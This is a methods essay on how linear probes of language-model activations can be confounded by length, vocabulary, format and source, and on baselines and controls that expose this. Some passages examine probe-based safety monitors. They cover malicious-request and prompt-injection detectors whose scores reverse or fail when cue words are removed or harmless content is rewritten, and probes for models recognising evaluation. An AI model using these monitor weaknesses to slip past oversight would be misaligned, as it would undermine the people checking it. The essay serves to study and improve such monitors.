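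The simplest control is a classifier that receives only the number of tokens and uses the same training and test split as the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this control to probes that predict whether a model's code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, against 0.881 for the probe. Removing the linear effect of length from every activation dimension lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842, so length explains little of its success.

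Length mattered more in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which trains probes to recognise specious methodology in sources. A length-only classifier scored 0.94 in one subject area and 0.49 in another, because the templates differed in length only in some areas. Removing the length direction from the activations lowered the main probe's average AUROC across subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79.

A linear correction for T can miss part of the effect, since the first token and the template contribute in proportion to 1/T. For lengths spread evenly between 50 and 500 tokens, a straight line in T accounts for only 71 percent of the variance in 1/T. The correction should therefore include 1/T as well. A linear length-only classifier should also include it if the classifier has to pick up more complicated differences in length. Another option, which avoids choosing a formula, is to compute the AUROC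 only from pairs of texts with nearly the same length, much as Liu and Shu compare comments within five length bands.

Liu and Shu's placebo test could also work for probes. They tested a published finding that conservative Reddit discussions became more uniform after late 2022 compared with liberal ones. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81 percent of the apparent difference. For a probe, one could replace each text with an unrelated text of the same length, keep the label, and then train and test as before. The amount by which the AUROC exceeds 0.5 would show how well the pooled activations predict the label through length alone. The replacements should come from a separate collection, because most texts of a given length in the original dataset may belong to the same class.

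Length is sometimes a legitimate signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that answer length predicts correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.965 on competition mathematics, where harder problems lead to longer answers. Correcting for length would remove real evidence about correctness, but it also shows what other measures add beyond length. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, which fell to 0.474 after correcting for length.

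A paper that reports a score for a pooled probe should give the exact range of tokens averaged, including whether it covers the first token and any template tokens. It should also report the distribution of text lengths in each class, any scaling of the pooled vectors, and the score of a length-only classifier. Once the activations are stored, it takes little compute to recalculate the averages without the first token and the template, then retrain the probe. If the AUROC drops sharply, the probe was relying on tokens that are the same in every text, probably through their share of the average.

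## Comparing a probe with classifiers that see only the words

A length-only classifier tests for one confound, which researchers must already suspect. A text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words without the model's activations, tests for differences in vocabulary all at once. If it matches the pooled probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network did more than preserve information about which words were in the text. If the probe does better, the difference can have several causes. Training the same probe at layer 0, and again on a network with random weights, helps to distinguish them.

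### TF-IDF and the cost of a weak baseline

To build the usual text-only baseline, one splits the texts exactly as for the probe, counts how often each word occurs in each text, and multiplies each count by

log(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number of training texts that contain the word. The product is the word's TF-IDF value, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. With 1,000 training texts, the factor is 0 for a word that occurs in all of them and 4.6 for a word that occurs in ten. The last step is to fit a logistic regression to these values, tune its penalty on large weights within the training set, and score it on the probe's test texts.

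Multiplying a word's counts by a fixed non-zero number doesn't let a linear classifier draw any new boundaries, because the classifier could change the word's weight instead. But if large weights are penalised, a larger factor for rare words lets them have the same effect with a smaller weight, which reduces the penalty. This helps if rare words indicate the class. If common words such as "I" or "not" matter more, plain counts may do better, so both are worth trying.

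A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares ways of finding sentences about corporate governance in company reports and news articles. The table gives each method's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the governance sentences and wrongly flags few others.

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
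| Share of words from a 16-term list | 0.128 |
| Proportions of 25 automatically generated topics | 0.373 |
| TF-IDF of single words and word pairs | 0.695 |
| Best probe | 0.733 |

The probe scores 0.605 higher than the word list but only 0.038 higher than TF-IDF. Both of these classifiers see only the words, so most of the probe's apparent advantage over the word list came from the weakness of that particular list.

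The best probe was 86.4 percent accurate on governance, compared with 85.6 percent for TF-IDF, a difference of 16 sentences out of 2,000. But that probe was the best of twelve combinations of four models and three pooling rules, while the TF-IDF result came from a single attempt. When the pooling rule was chosen on validation data, probes on the four models scored 85.9 to 86.3 percent, plus or minus about 1.5 points. They therefore tied with TF-IDF in accuracy, although they kept a small lead in AUROC (about 0.91 against 0.894).

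### The same probe at layer 0

A TF-IDF classifier has no access to the network, but it also differs from a pooled probe in other ways. It has a separate weight for every word, no information about which words are similar, and usually its own tuning procedure. Using a probe on averaged layer-0 activations instead removes most of these differences, because it has the same number of dimensions, pooling rule and training procedure as the probe at a later layer. It is still only a classifier on token frequencies, so any improvement in score at a later layer must come from the layers in between.

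If the layer-0 probe beats TF-IDF, similarity between embeddings has probably helped. If TF-IDF does better, the embeddings may have too few dimensions to capture the distinctions between words that matter, or one of the two classifiers may be badly tuned. In the emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues, the layer-0 probe and TF-IDF differed by only one correct answer on 800 test texts. The layer-11 probe classified 63.6 percent of the texts correctly, against 54.6 percent for TF-IDF, a lead of 72 texts. The researchers chose the layer by cross-validation on the training texts, so the choice of layer did not inflate this lead. They also left the start token out of the average.

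The probe and the word-only classifiers need the same number of labelled texts, because giving TF-IDF fewer would overstate what the network adds. With only 80 training texts per emotion, Bollepally and colleagues' layer-11 probe was right 58.7 percent of the time, more often than TF-IDF was with 320.

Training the probe and the TF-IDF classifier on increasing numbers of labelled texts could also help explain a gap between them. If the probe is ahead because it uses similarities between words, the gap should shrink as labels are added, since the TF-IDF classifier will have enough examples to learn each synonym separately. A gap due to word order should remain, because word counts don't record order.

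### Networks with random weights

A probe can also succeed because of the network's architecture rather than anything the network learned in training. One can test this by training the same probe on a copy of the network with randomised weights. Randomising every weight, including the embeddings, removes everything training contributed. Randomising only the layers above the embeddings preserves word similarity, so comparing this copy with the trained network isolates what those layers learned.

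Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, kept the trained word vectors but used random sentence encoders to measure how much the encoders of the time gained from training. Their simplest random encoder multiplied each word's 300-dimensional vector by a fixed random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pooled the results over the sentence. They trained only the logistic regression on top. They also tried two random recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word.

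On ten standard tasks, the best random encoder for each task scored on average only 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on a large set of annotated sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Choosing the best of three random encoders for each task favours them slightly, and SkipThought used older word vectors. Even so, most of the success of these encoders evidently came from the word vectors.

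Wieting and Kiela also argue that a baseline should have as many dimensions as the encoder. In classifying questions by type, pooled 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5 percent, random projections of them to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8, and InferSent scored 90.8. The projection thus closed most of the gap between the word vectors and InferSent without any encoder training. On film reviews, it added only 0.1 points. With mean pooling alone, the projection cannot give a linear classifier any new boundaries, because the projected averages still span at most 300 dimensions. Max pooling, or setting negative values to zero, removes this limit. A layer-0 probe on a language model automatically has the right number of dimensions.

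A fully random transformer still preserves word counts, because random embeddings are enough for that. It can also record some word order, which a layer-0 average cannot. Untrained attention spreads almost evenly over a token and those before it, so early tokens contribute to the vectors of many later ones. With perfectly even attention, the first token of a 100-token text makes up 5.2 percent of the average attention output, the fiftieth 0.7 percent and the last 0.01 percent. A probe on an untrained transformer might therefore distinguish a complaint that opens with "sorry" from a thank-you note that ends with it.

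In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with 1.25 to 35 million parameters, on about two million machine-written stories. The prompt for each story specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature. To compare early and later layers, they trained probes to recover these labels from one vector per story. The pooling rule was learned along with the probe, so the vectors were not plain averages.

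In the larger models, probe accuracy was about 30 percent lower near the first layers than at its peak, which Finke and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned to detect the labels internally. Switching off attention in the trained network also tests such a claim. No token can then receive information from another, so the probe sees only a bag of tokens at every layer. If its score hardly falls, the probe can read the label without the model combining information from different words. A large fall is harder to interpret, because the later layers learned to work with attention and may function badly without it.

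A random network can also score badly for reasons unrelated to the words. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) used a linear map to transfer probes from one language model to others. On a randomly initialised network, included as a control, the transferred probes reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. A probe trained directly on that network's pooled activations might do much better, so the result is weak evidence of how well word counts would predict the same labels.

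The table lists what could explain a probe's lead over each baseline.

| Baseline | Possible sources of the probe's lead |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF | word similarity, context, or text that the baseline did not receive |
| Layer 0 | better vectors for single tokens, or context |
| Attention switched off | context, or damage to the later layers |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | anything the layers above learned |
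| All weights random | anything learned in training, including word similarity |

### Reasoning steps: a probe that beats the words

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean-pooled probe that outperforms its text-only baselines on three models. The models solved mathematical problems step by step, and GPT-5 divided their written reasoning into short spans and labelled each one. The eight labels were extracting given information, translating it into symbols, splitting the problem into parts, recalling a formula, deduction, algebra, arithmetic, and stating the final answer.

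For spans longer than 50 tokens, the researchers used a 50-token window around the token where the model's prediction was least certain. They averaged the activations, scaled each average to unit length, reduced it to 128 dimensions, and then used the labels to reduce it to seven. For each operation, the probe's direction ran from the average of all other training spans to the average of the spans labelled with that operation. Each operation had at most 300 training spans and 60 test spans.

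The text-only baselines were logistic regressions on word counts and on TF-IDF, with the same splits, class balancing and labels as the probe. The researchers report the better result. A third baseline used only the span's position in the reasoning, divided into 50 intervals. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each operation from the other seven, averaged over all eight.

| Model | Position only | Best text-only baseline | Mean-pooled probe |
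|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Words alone account for four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing in Qwen3-8B, and nine-tenths in Qwen2.5-7B. The rest does not depend on a lucky choice of layer, since the probe's average over layers 10 to 30 of Qwen3-8B is even higher, at 0.966. The text-only baseline did slightly better than the probe on only one operation, splitting a problem into parts, by a measure that rewards precision. People and models tend to announce this step in stock phrases.

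Position doesn't explain the lead either, because the AUROC was still between 0.916 and 0.973 when the researchers compared only spans from the same fifth of the reasoning. Their procedure also doesn't separate every set of labels. When they applied it to five kinds of passage in a *Harry Potter* novel, such as questions and speculation, the AUROC averaged 0.551 across layers, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations with the same number of examples per label.

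The text-only classifiers received just the words of the span, while the probe's activations could also contain information from everything before it. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, that token's score for the correct operation fell. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from the words just before the span, because an algebraic step often follows a recalled formula. A text-only baseline that also received those words and the position would be a closer match to the probe.

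### Tests with matched and competing vocabulary

Jeong and colleagues also tested their trained probe on selected spans, without retraining it. For each span A they found a span B with similar words but a different operation, and a span C with the same operation but different words. They then calculated

|score(A) − score(B)| − |score(A) − score(C)|

which is positive if the probe places A closer to the span with the same operation than to the one with similar words. The median was positive for all eight operations, and clearly above zero for five. For algebra and arithmetic, only about 61 percent of spans gave a positive result.

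This rules out a probe that responds to overall similarity in wording, but not one that responds to a few cue words, because A and B may share dozens of ordinary words and differ in the one that identifies the operation. A classifier trained on word counts could pass the same test by giving the ordinary words no weight.

To test whether the probe relies on cue words, the researchers listed the top 5 percent of words associated with each operation and selected test spans that contained words typical of a different operation. The probe's AUROC was still 0.919 on Qwen3-8B and 0.884 on Qwen2.5-7B. But these spans can also contain cue words for their own operation, and the researchers give no text-only score on them. If a classifier using only word counts also scored 0.9, the test would provide little evidence about the network.

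The scores of individual tokens provide more direct evidence. Jeong and colleagues took words that were common in spans of two different operations, such as "is", "so" and "the", and compared each word's activations across the two operations. The scores overlapped in early layers but separated by operation in middle and late layers. A word's identity can't explain a difference between two occurrences of that word, so attention must have brought in information from its context. That information may be as simple as which words came before.

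Digits and formulas could be another cue. The AUROC was 0.917 on 49 spans in which they made up 50 to 75 percent of the tokens, though it dropped to 0.816 for arithmetic.

The probes also worked on two other question sets without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.948. The labels are uncertain because GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 spans. Of the 608 questions for Qwen3-8B, 14 appeared in both the training and test sets, which is probably too few to matter much.

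### Why averages separate at earlier layers

The single-token version of Jeong and colleagues' probe uses the middle token of each span, so it has the same number of examples as the mean-pooled version, but it does worse. Without the supervised reduction to seven dimensions, its AUROC on Qwen3-8B, averaged over the middle layers, is 0.873, against 0.938 for the pooled version. The gap is similar on the other two models.

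Single-token probes improve from the early layers to the middle ones, whereas mean-pooled probes often separate the operations well from the early layers on. Jeong and colleagues explain this by how the signal is distributed within a span. In early layers, token scores vary a lot within a span because a few cue words score high and the rest do not. The variation falls towards the middle layers as more tokens come to carry the signal, then rises slightly near the final layers. An average includes the cue words wherever they are, but the span's middle token is usually not one of them.

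A pooled probe is most likely to be relying on word frequencies at an early layer where the averaged activations separate the classes but a single token's activation doesn't. Pooled probes therefore tend to give too early an estimate of the layer at which a model "forms" a concept. Plotting the layer-0 score as a horizontal line makes this easier to see, because only the rise above that line needs an explanation beyond token frequencies.

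### Misleading words

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both their probes and their baselines on texts with misleading words. Their probes predict whether a user's request requires an AI system to look something up, whether it requires the system to process the information, and whether it requires the system to change something, for example by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right.

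The researchers trained all the classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. The special test set had 220 requests whose wording suggested a wrong answer. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which sounds like a reason to check an inventory, but the number the user asks for is already in the request. GPT-5 wrote candidate requests for this set, Claude Sonnet 5 screened them, and the researchers finalized the set before testing any classifier on it.

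| Classifier | Ordinary requests (%) | Misleading requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF of words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| The same with fragments of words | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5, a separate sentence encoder | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |

When the words were misleading, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from the 7–9 points seen on ordinary text to 20–24, so the probes rely less on those words than the baselines do. But the probes' own scores fell by more than 30 points, and their lead on ordinary text didn't show how much they also depend on wording. On requests with misleading cues about processing, the TF-IDF classifiers were right 44 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 67 percent of the time.

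Words are a legitimate signal of whether a request changes anything, because the labelling rule depends on the explicit verbs. For example, "find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user plans to book one. On the misleading requests for this question, TF-IDF was right 79 percent of the time and the Llama probe 97 percent.

E5 is a trained network that can take word order into account, so it is not strictly a text-only baseline. Comparing a probe with it tests whether a label is easier to read from the model under study than from a general-purpose encoder. In the governance study, a similar encoder scored 92.5 percent on a related topic, sentences about social issues, slightly above the best probe's 92.2. TF-IDF scored 86.5. So the language models capture something that word counts miss, but the encoder captures it too.

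These results do not all concern averages, because the studies formed their text vectors differently.

| Study | Vector for each text | Best word-based baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | mean of up to 50 tokens | AUROC 0.849 | AUROC 0.937 |
| Bollepally and colleagues | mean without the start token | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, governance | largest value in each dimension | 85.6% | 86.4% |
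| Choo and colleagues | last token of the prompt | 86.0% | 92.5–94.8% |

Choo and colleagues' probes can use only the information that attention has moved to the last token, so their success does not show that a mean-pooled probe would resist misleading words equally well. The governance study also tried mean pooling, and on its other two topics, mean-pooled probes on three of the models beat TF-IDF by 5.7 to 6.1 points for environmental sentences and 4.6 to 5.2 points for social ones.

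### What ties and gaps leave open

A model may still represent a concept even if a probe for it only matches TF-IDF. If the words in a dataset predict the label, the probe has little to gain from anything else the network computes, and it may learn the vocabulary because that is the easiest signal to find. Labels can also limit both classifiers. In the emotion study, neither classifier could reliably tell "afraid" from "terrified", perhaps because people use the two words for the same situations.

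Unclear labels do not fully explain the tie on governance. Classifiers fine-tuned for the topic reached 89.7 percent on the same dataset, about three points more than the best probe, so the text contained useful information that TF-IDF did not use. Either the language models did not represent that information or the linear probes failed to extract it, and this comparison does not show which.

A gap between a probe and a word-only classifier is also ambiguous. In the emotion study, layer 0 tied with TF-IDF, which suggests that word similarity in the raw embeddings made little difference. But the nine points that layer 11 adds could still come partly from better vectors for single words rather than from context.

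Switching off attention would test this but could disrupt the later layers. Another control leaves the network intact and replaces each layer-11 activation with the average layer-11 activation of the same token over many other texts, before pooling and training as before. The new vectors keep any improvement in how the network represents single words but contain nothing about the particular text except its token counts. If the probe still scored near 63.6 percent, better word vectors could explain the gap. If its score fell to about 54.5 percent, the gain would have to come from context.

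## Changing the texts so that words no longer give the answer

Researchers can choose or rewrite the texts so that word counts no longer predict the label, instead of measuring how well they predict it. A probe that still succeeds must be using something other than word counts. But rewritten texts often contain new cues, and some edits change what the model computes as well as what the probe can read.

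### Sentiment and negation in Gemma 3 1B

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained mean-pooled probes for two tasks on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The first task was to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. The training and test sets shared none of these adjectives, yet the probe classified every held-out prompt correctly at layer 0. An unseen word such as "glorious" has an embedding close to that of "wonderful", so the probe didn't need anything the network computes.

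The second task combined sentiment with negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" count as negative. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the adjective's sentiment and the presence of "not", so changing either one alone reverses it. The table gives the accuracy on held-out prompts.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
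| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

Word counts cannot solve this task, for the same reason that they cannot rank both "good" above "bad" and "not bad" above "not good". The first ranking requires a higher weight for "good" than for "bad", and the second requires the reverse.

A layer-0 probe could still get three of the four combinations right, for instance by labelling everything positive except "not wonderful". Word counts alone can therefore give 75 percent accuracy in principle, and Leung's probe exceeds this only from layer 5 on. Training doesn't normally reach 75 percent at layer 0 if all four combinations are equally common, because the positive and negative prompts then have almost the same average vector, which explains the 0.500 there.

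Both experiments are small, with 144 training and 48 test prompts for plain sentiment, and 192 and 64 for the combined label. A perfect score on 64 independent prompts would be compatible with an error rate of up to 4.6 percent. These prompts share templates, so they are not independent, and the error rate could be even higher. The ups and downs between layers 1 and 3 may be due to chance, but the climb from 0.500 to 1.000 is much too large to be.

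Other work suggests how the network might do it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that early attention layers move information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Adding that information to the adjective's vector is not enough, because the same contradiction as before applies to a linear probe on the sum, so some nonlinear step must combine the two. Reading negation doesn't require averaging, since probes on single token positions in the middle layers predict polarity perfectly in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026).

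A probe may be able to read an XOR that the model doesn't use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* considers the possibility that models represent such combinations as a side effect of other computation. One could check this by probing for the XOR of the adjective's sentiment with something irrelevant, such as which of two templates the prompt uses. If that XOR also became readable by layer 8, the negation result would be weak evidence that the model had worked out what "not terrible" means. Leung claims only that the combined label becomes readable by layer 8, not that the model computes it there.

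### Shuffled words

Shuffling a text's tokens leaves its layer-0 average unchanged, so a mean-pooled probe at layer 0 returns the same score. At later layers the score can change, but an unchanged score there doesn't prove that the probe only counts words, because the model may have recovered the meaning of the scrambled text by that layer.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and gave the result to language models. The models still answered 62 to 90 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 0 to 3 percent when random words replaced the originals. They may have found some of the answers among the shuffled words. Still, a probe for some property of the reasoning could keep its score on shuffled text because the model had recovered that property, not because the probe was counting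 words.

The result also depends on whether one shuffles words or tokens. Shuffling tokens breaks longer words into scattered fragments, and it reduced accuracy on the same problems to between 1 and 3 percent for two of the models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a trigger that switches a model's output to French. The model preferred French on 98 percent of prompts with the trigger intact and on 12 percent with its tokens scrambled, but rearranging whole words largely preserved the effect. A drop after token shuffling may therefore mean only that the model no longer recognises the words.

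For some labels, we would expect a probe to keep working after the words are shuffled. A few words in any order are usually enough to identify a language, for example, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) finds that the features associated with particular languages stay largely the same when the word order is random. When a label is supposed to depend on word order, pairs like the two sentences about the spoon and the cupcake are a better test than shuffling, because both sentences are ordinary text.

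### Removed and replaced cue words

Another way to stop a probe from relying on particular words is to remove the most predictive ones. *The Illusion of Intent* did this for linear probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. Across several language models, their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUROC below 0.10 means that the ranking is reversed. If the edit had only removed the signal, the AUROC would have been about 0.5. Changing the sign of the score would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the edited prompts still differ strongly along the probe's direction, but with the opposite sign.

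Suppose malicious prompts have an average score of 2 and harmless ones 0, and the cue words contribute 4 to the malicious score. Removing those words lowers the malicious average to −2, below the harmless average. The reversal might also come from traces of the editing, if it changed one class more than the other. Either way, the probes depended heavily on the cue words, though the activations may still contain other information about intent. The same study found further weaknesses on pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. In a small pilot, training on such pairs made probes more robust.

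*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaced harmful content instead of deleting it. The classifiers read the last token's activation in the last layer and separated harmful questions from ordinary instructions with about 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn each harmful question into a harmless one with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" for "How to make a bomb". Accuracy on the rewritten questions was between 8 and 37 percent, which means the classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 percent of them as harmful.

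When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless questions, accuracy on two of the datasets recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. The classifiers had evidently learned how harmful questions in these datasets begin and how they are structured, because the training data contained few harmless questions phrased that way. Individual words also affected the classifiers, which had a false alarm rate of 40 to 80 percent on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a Python process.

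### Alarming words in both classes

The questions with alarming vocabulary come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts written to use the same alarming words in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while the matching question about killing a person is unsafe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on this set for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes use the mean activation of the last eight tokens, which is nearly all of a prompt as short as the Python question.

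Tsatsos always tested on a type of prompt and its counterpart, both absent from training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best of several text-only classifiers, based on short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the alarming words. But "Python process" and "person" are different words, and the network represents similar words in similar ways, which can help a probe. The study has no layer-0 probe, so it doesn't show how much of the lead requires combining "kill" with its object.

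The lead mostly shrank on prompts from other sources. Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
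| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and 29 to 42 percent of the benign but alarming ones. They flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they would have looked far more precise in a test whose only harmless prompts were ordinary instructions.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Matched pairs go further by holding everything fixed except the property of interest. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built such pairs for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. The usual test of an injection probe compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same conversations. A classifier given only the position in the conversation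 and some text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

The researchers therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin" (the same moment of the same task, without the injection) and a "look-alike" (a harmless notice formatted like the attack). All probes read the last token before the agent's reply. The table gives medians over six open models for applications that also occur in the training data.

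| Probe | AUROC, attack against twin | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
| Different classifier, same data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| That classifier, with matched examples | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

In the usual evaluation, all three scored close to 1.00. The standard probe ranked most attacks above their twins, so it detected something about the injection, but its scores also depended on the point in the conversation and on the formatting.

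Each kind of matched example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. Adding only twins to the training data reduced false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 percent but left false alarms on look-alikes at 89 percent. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes to 12 percent. Matched training data can therefore protect only against confounds that somebody has thought of. In new applications, the improved probe raised few false alarms, but at its default threshold it caught only 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95 percent for the standard probe.

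Paired texts can also differ only in the words that define the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a direction for "the model is being tested" from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request, and the other presents it as a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark. According to the paper, such a direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Even if that is right, the direction could still largely encode words like "benchmark" and "test", because the prompts in each pair differ in exactly those words.

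### Withheld context

Some labels depend on how two parts of a text relate. Whether an answer is grounded or hallucinated depends on the documents it is supposed to summarise, so a classifier that sees only the answer shouldn't be able to tell which it is. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura ran language models on the answer alone, on the question and answer, and on the question, documents and answer together.

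On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe given the full input reached an AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) of 0.97. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive examples. The answer alone accounted for 80.6 percent of the improvement over guessing. If half the answers were positive, for instance, a probe given only the answer would reach an AUPRC of about 0.88. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the false answers, a probe given only the answer did almost as well as one given the full input, presumably because the model's answers differ in style from the originals.

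The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions with true and false answers written by people, and adding the question gave a modest but consistent improvement. The weakness is therefore mostly in how people build the datasets. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* similarly argues that detectors owe part of their success to the question alone, and that this part does not carry over to other kinds of question.

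Withholding the context shows how much of a score can be achieved without it. The remaining 19.4 percent on PHANTOM may not all come from checking the answer against the documents, because the documents may contain cues of their own. A stricter design would pair every answer with two sets of documents, one that supports it and one that does not, so that each answer occurs equally often in both classes, as each reply does in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data.

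### Crossing format with label

Researchers who study whether models recognise tests usually compare benchmark questions with requests from real users. These differ in both purpose and format, because benchmark questions often follow a rigid template. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated purpose from format by using prompts from all four combinations of the two. The evaluation prompts were standard benchmark questions and opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test. The deployment prompts were real user requests, either unchanged or rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 as benchmark questions.

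Both probes use the activation at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained only on benchmark questions and original requests of similar length, and the other on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Purpose | Trained on two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
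| Dialogue openings | evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe sorted the prompts by format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without the template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template and not the style. Its near-perfect score on its own kind of data is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the template, even if a multiple-choice request looks enough like a test for "evaluation" to be a reasonable answer.

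The data don't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept. A single opening line from a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a score of 100 percent on these lines probably means that the probe detected which dataset they came from. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, although these prompts were written to test models. Crossing two properties removes the link between them, but each of the four groups still has its own source, and a probe can learn which sources go with which label. Testing on evaluation and deployment prompts from new sources would expose this.

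### Regressing out a confound

Where rewriting texts is impractical, researchers sometimes remove a confound from the activations instead. They fit a linear regression that predicts each activation from the confound, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on what is left. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. It used 250 deductive problems from one benchmark, 250 inductive problems from a second and 250 abductive problems from a third. Abductive problems require finding the best explanation of some observations.

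At layer 32, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

But every deductive problem came from the first benchmark, every inductive one from the second and every abductive one from the third, so source and label are the same variable. For a problem from source k, the regression on source alone predicts the average activation of that source, mₖ, and leaves

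residual = h − mₖ

The residuals of each source, and hence of each kind of reasoning, average to zero, even when the number of options and the response length are included. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) restates a theorem, proved in *LEACE* (2023), that if all classes have the same average vector, the best linear predictor gives the same output for every input. Accuracy must then be at chance, apart from small deviations caused by sampling and by the penalty in the ridge regression that Sahoo and colleagues used.

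The outcome was therefore guaranteed, whatever the network computes. The same procedure would reduce the 99-percent-accurate Othello probe to chance if every "mine" example came from one file and every "yours" example from another. The result shows only that reasoning cannot be separated from source in these data. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

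Their other checks don't settle the matter. A probe still separated the deductive from the inductive problems almost perfectly when all had four answer options, so the number of options isn't the whole explanation. A classifier that received only the number of options was right 33.3 percent of the time. The researchers take this as partial separation, but guessing achieves the same score. A working classifier should have reached 66.7 percent, because it could identify all the abductive problems, the only ones with two options, and get half of the rest right by guessing.

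The probe read the last token of the prompt, so a probe can separate confounded datasets almost perfectly without averaging. All prompts end with the same instruction, so this token is the same in every prompt and its activation at layer 0 is identical for all three classes. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100 percent at layer 32, much as it did for negation in Gemma, but here the rise may only reflect attention carrying information about the benchmark to the last position. A rise from chance is evidence that the model computed the label only if no simpler cue that attention could collect also predicts it.

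Regression is informative if the confound and the label overlap only partly, as prompt length and code correctness do. The brain-imaging study *Family lexicon* uses regression to control for the length of the names of people and places. It fits the regression on the training examples alone, so that no information from the test set leaks into the correction, and then applies it to both sets.

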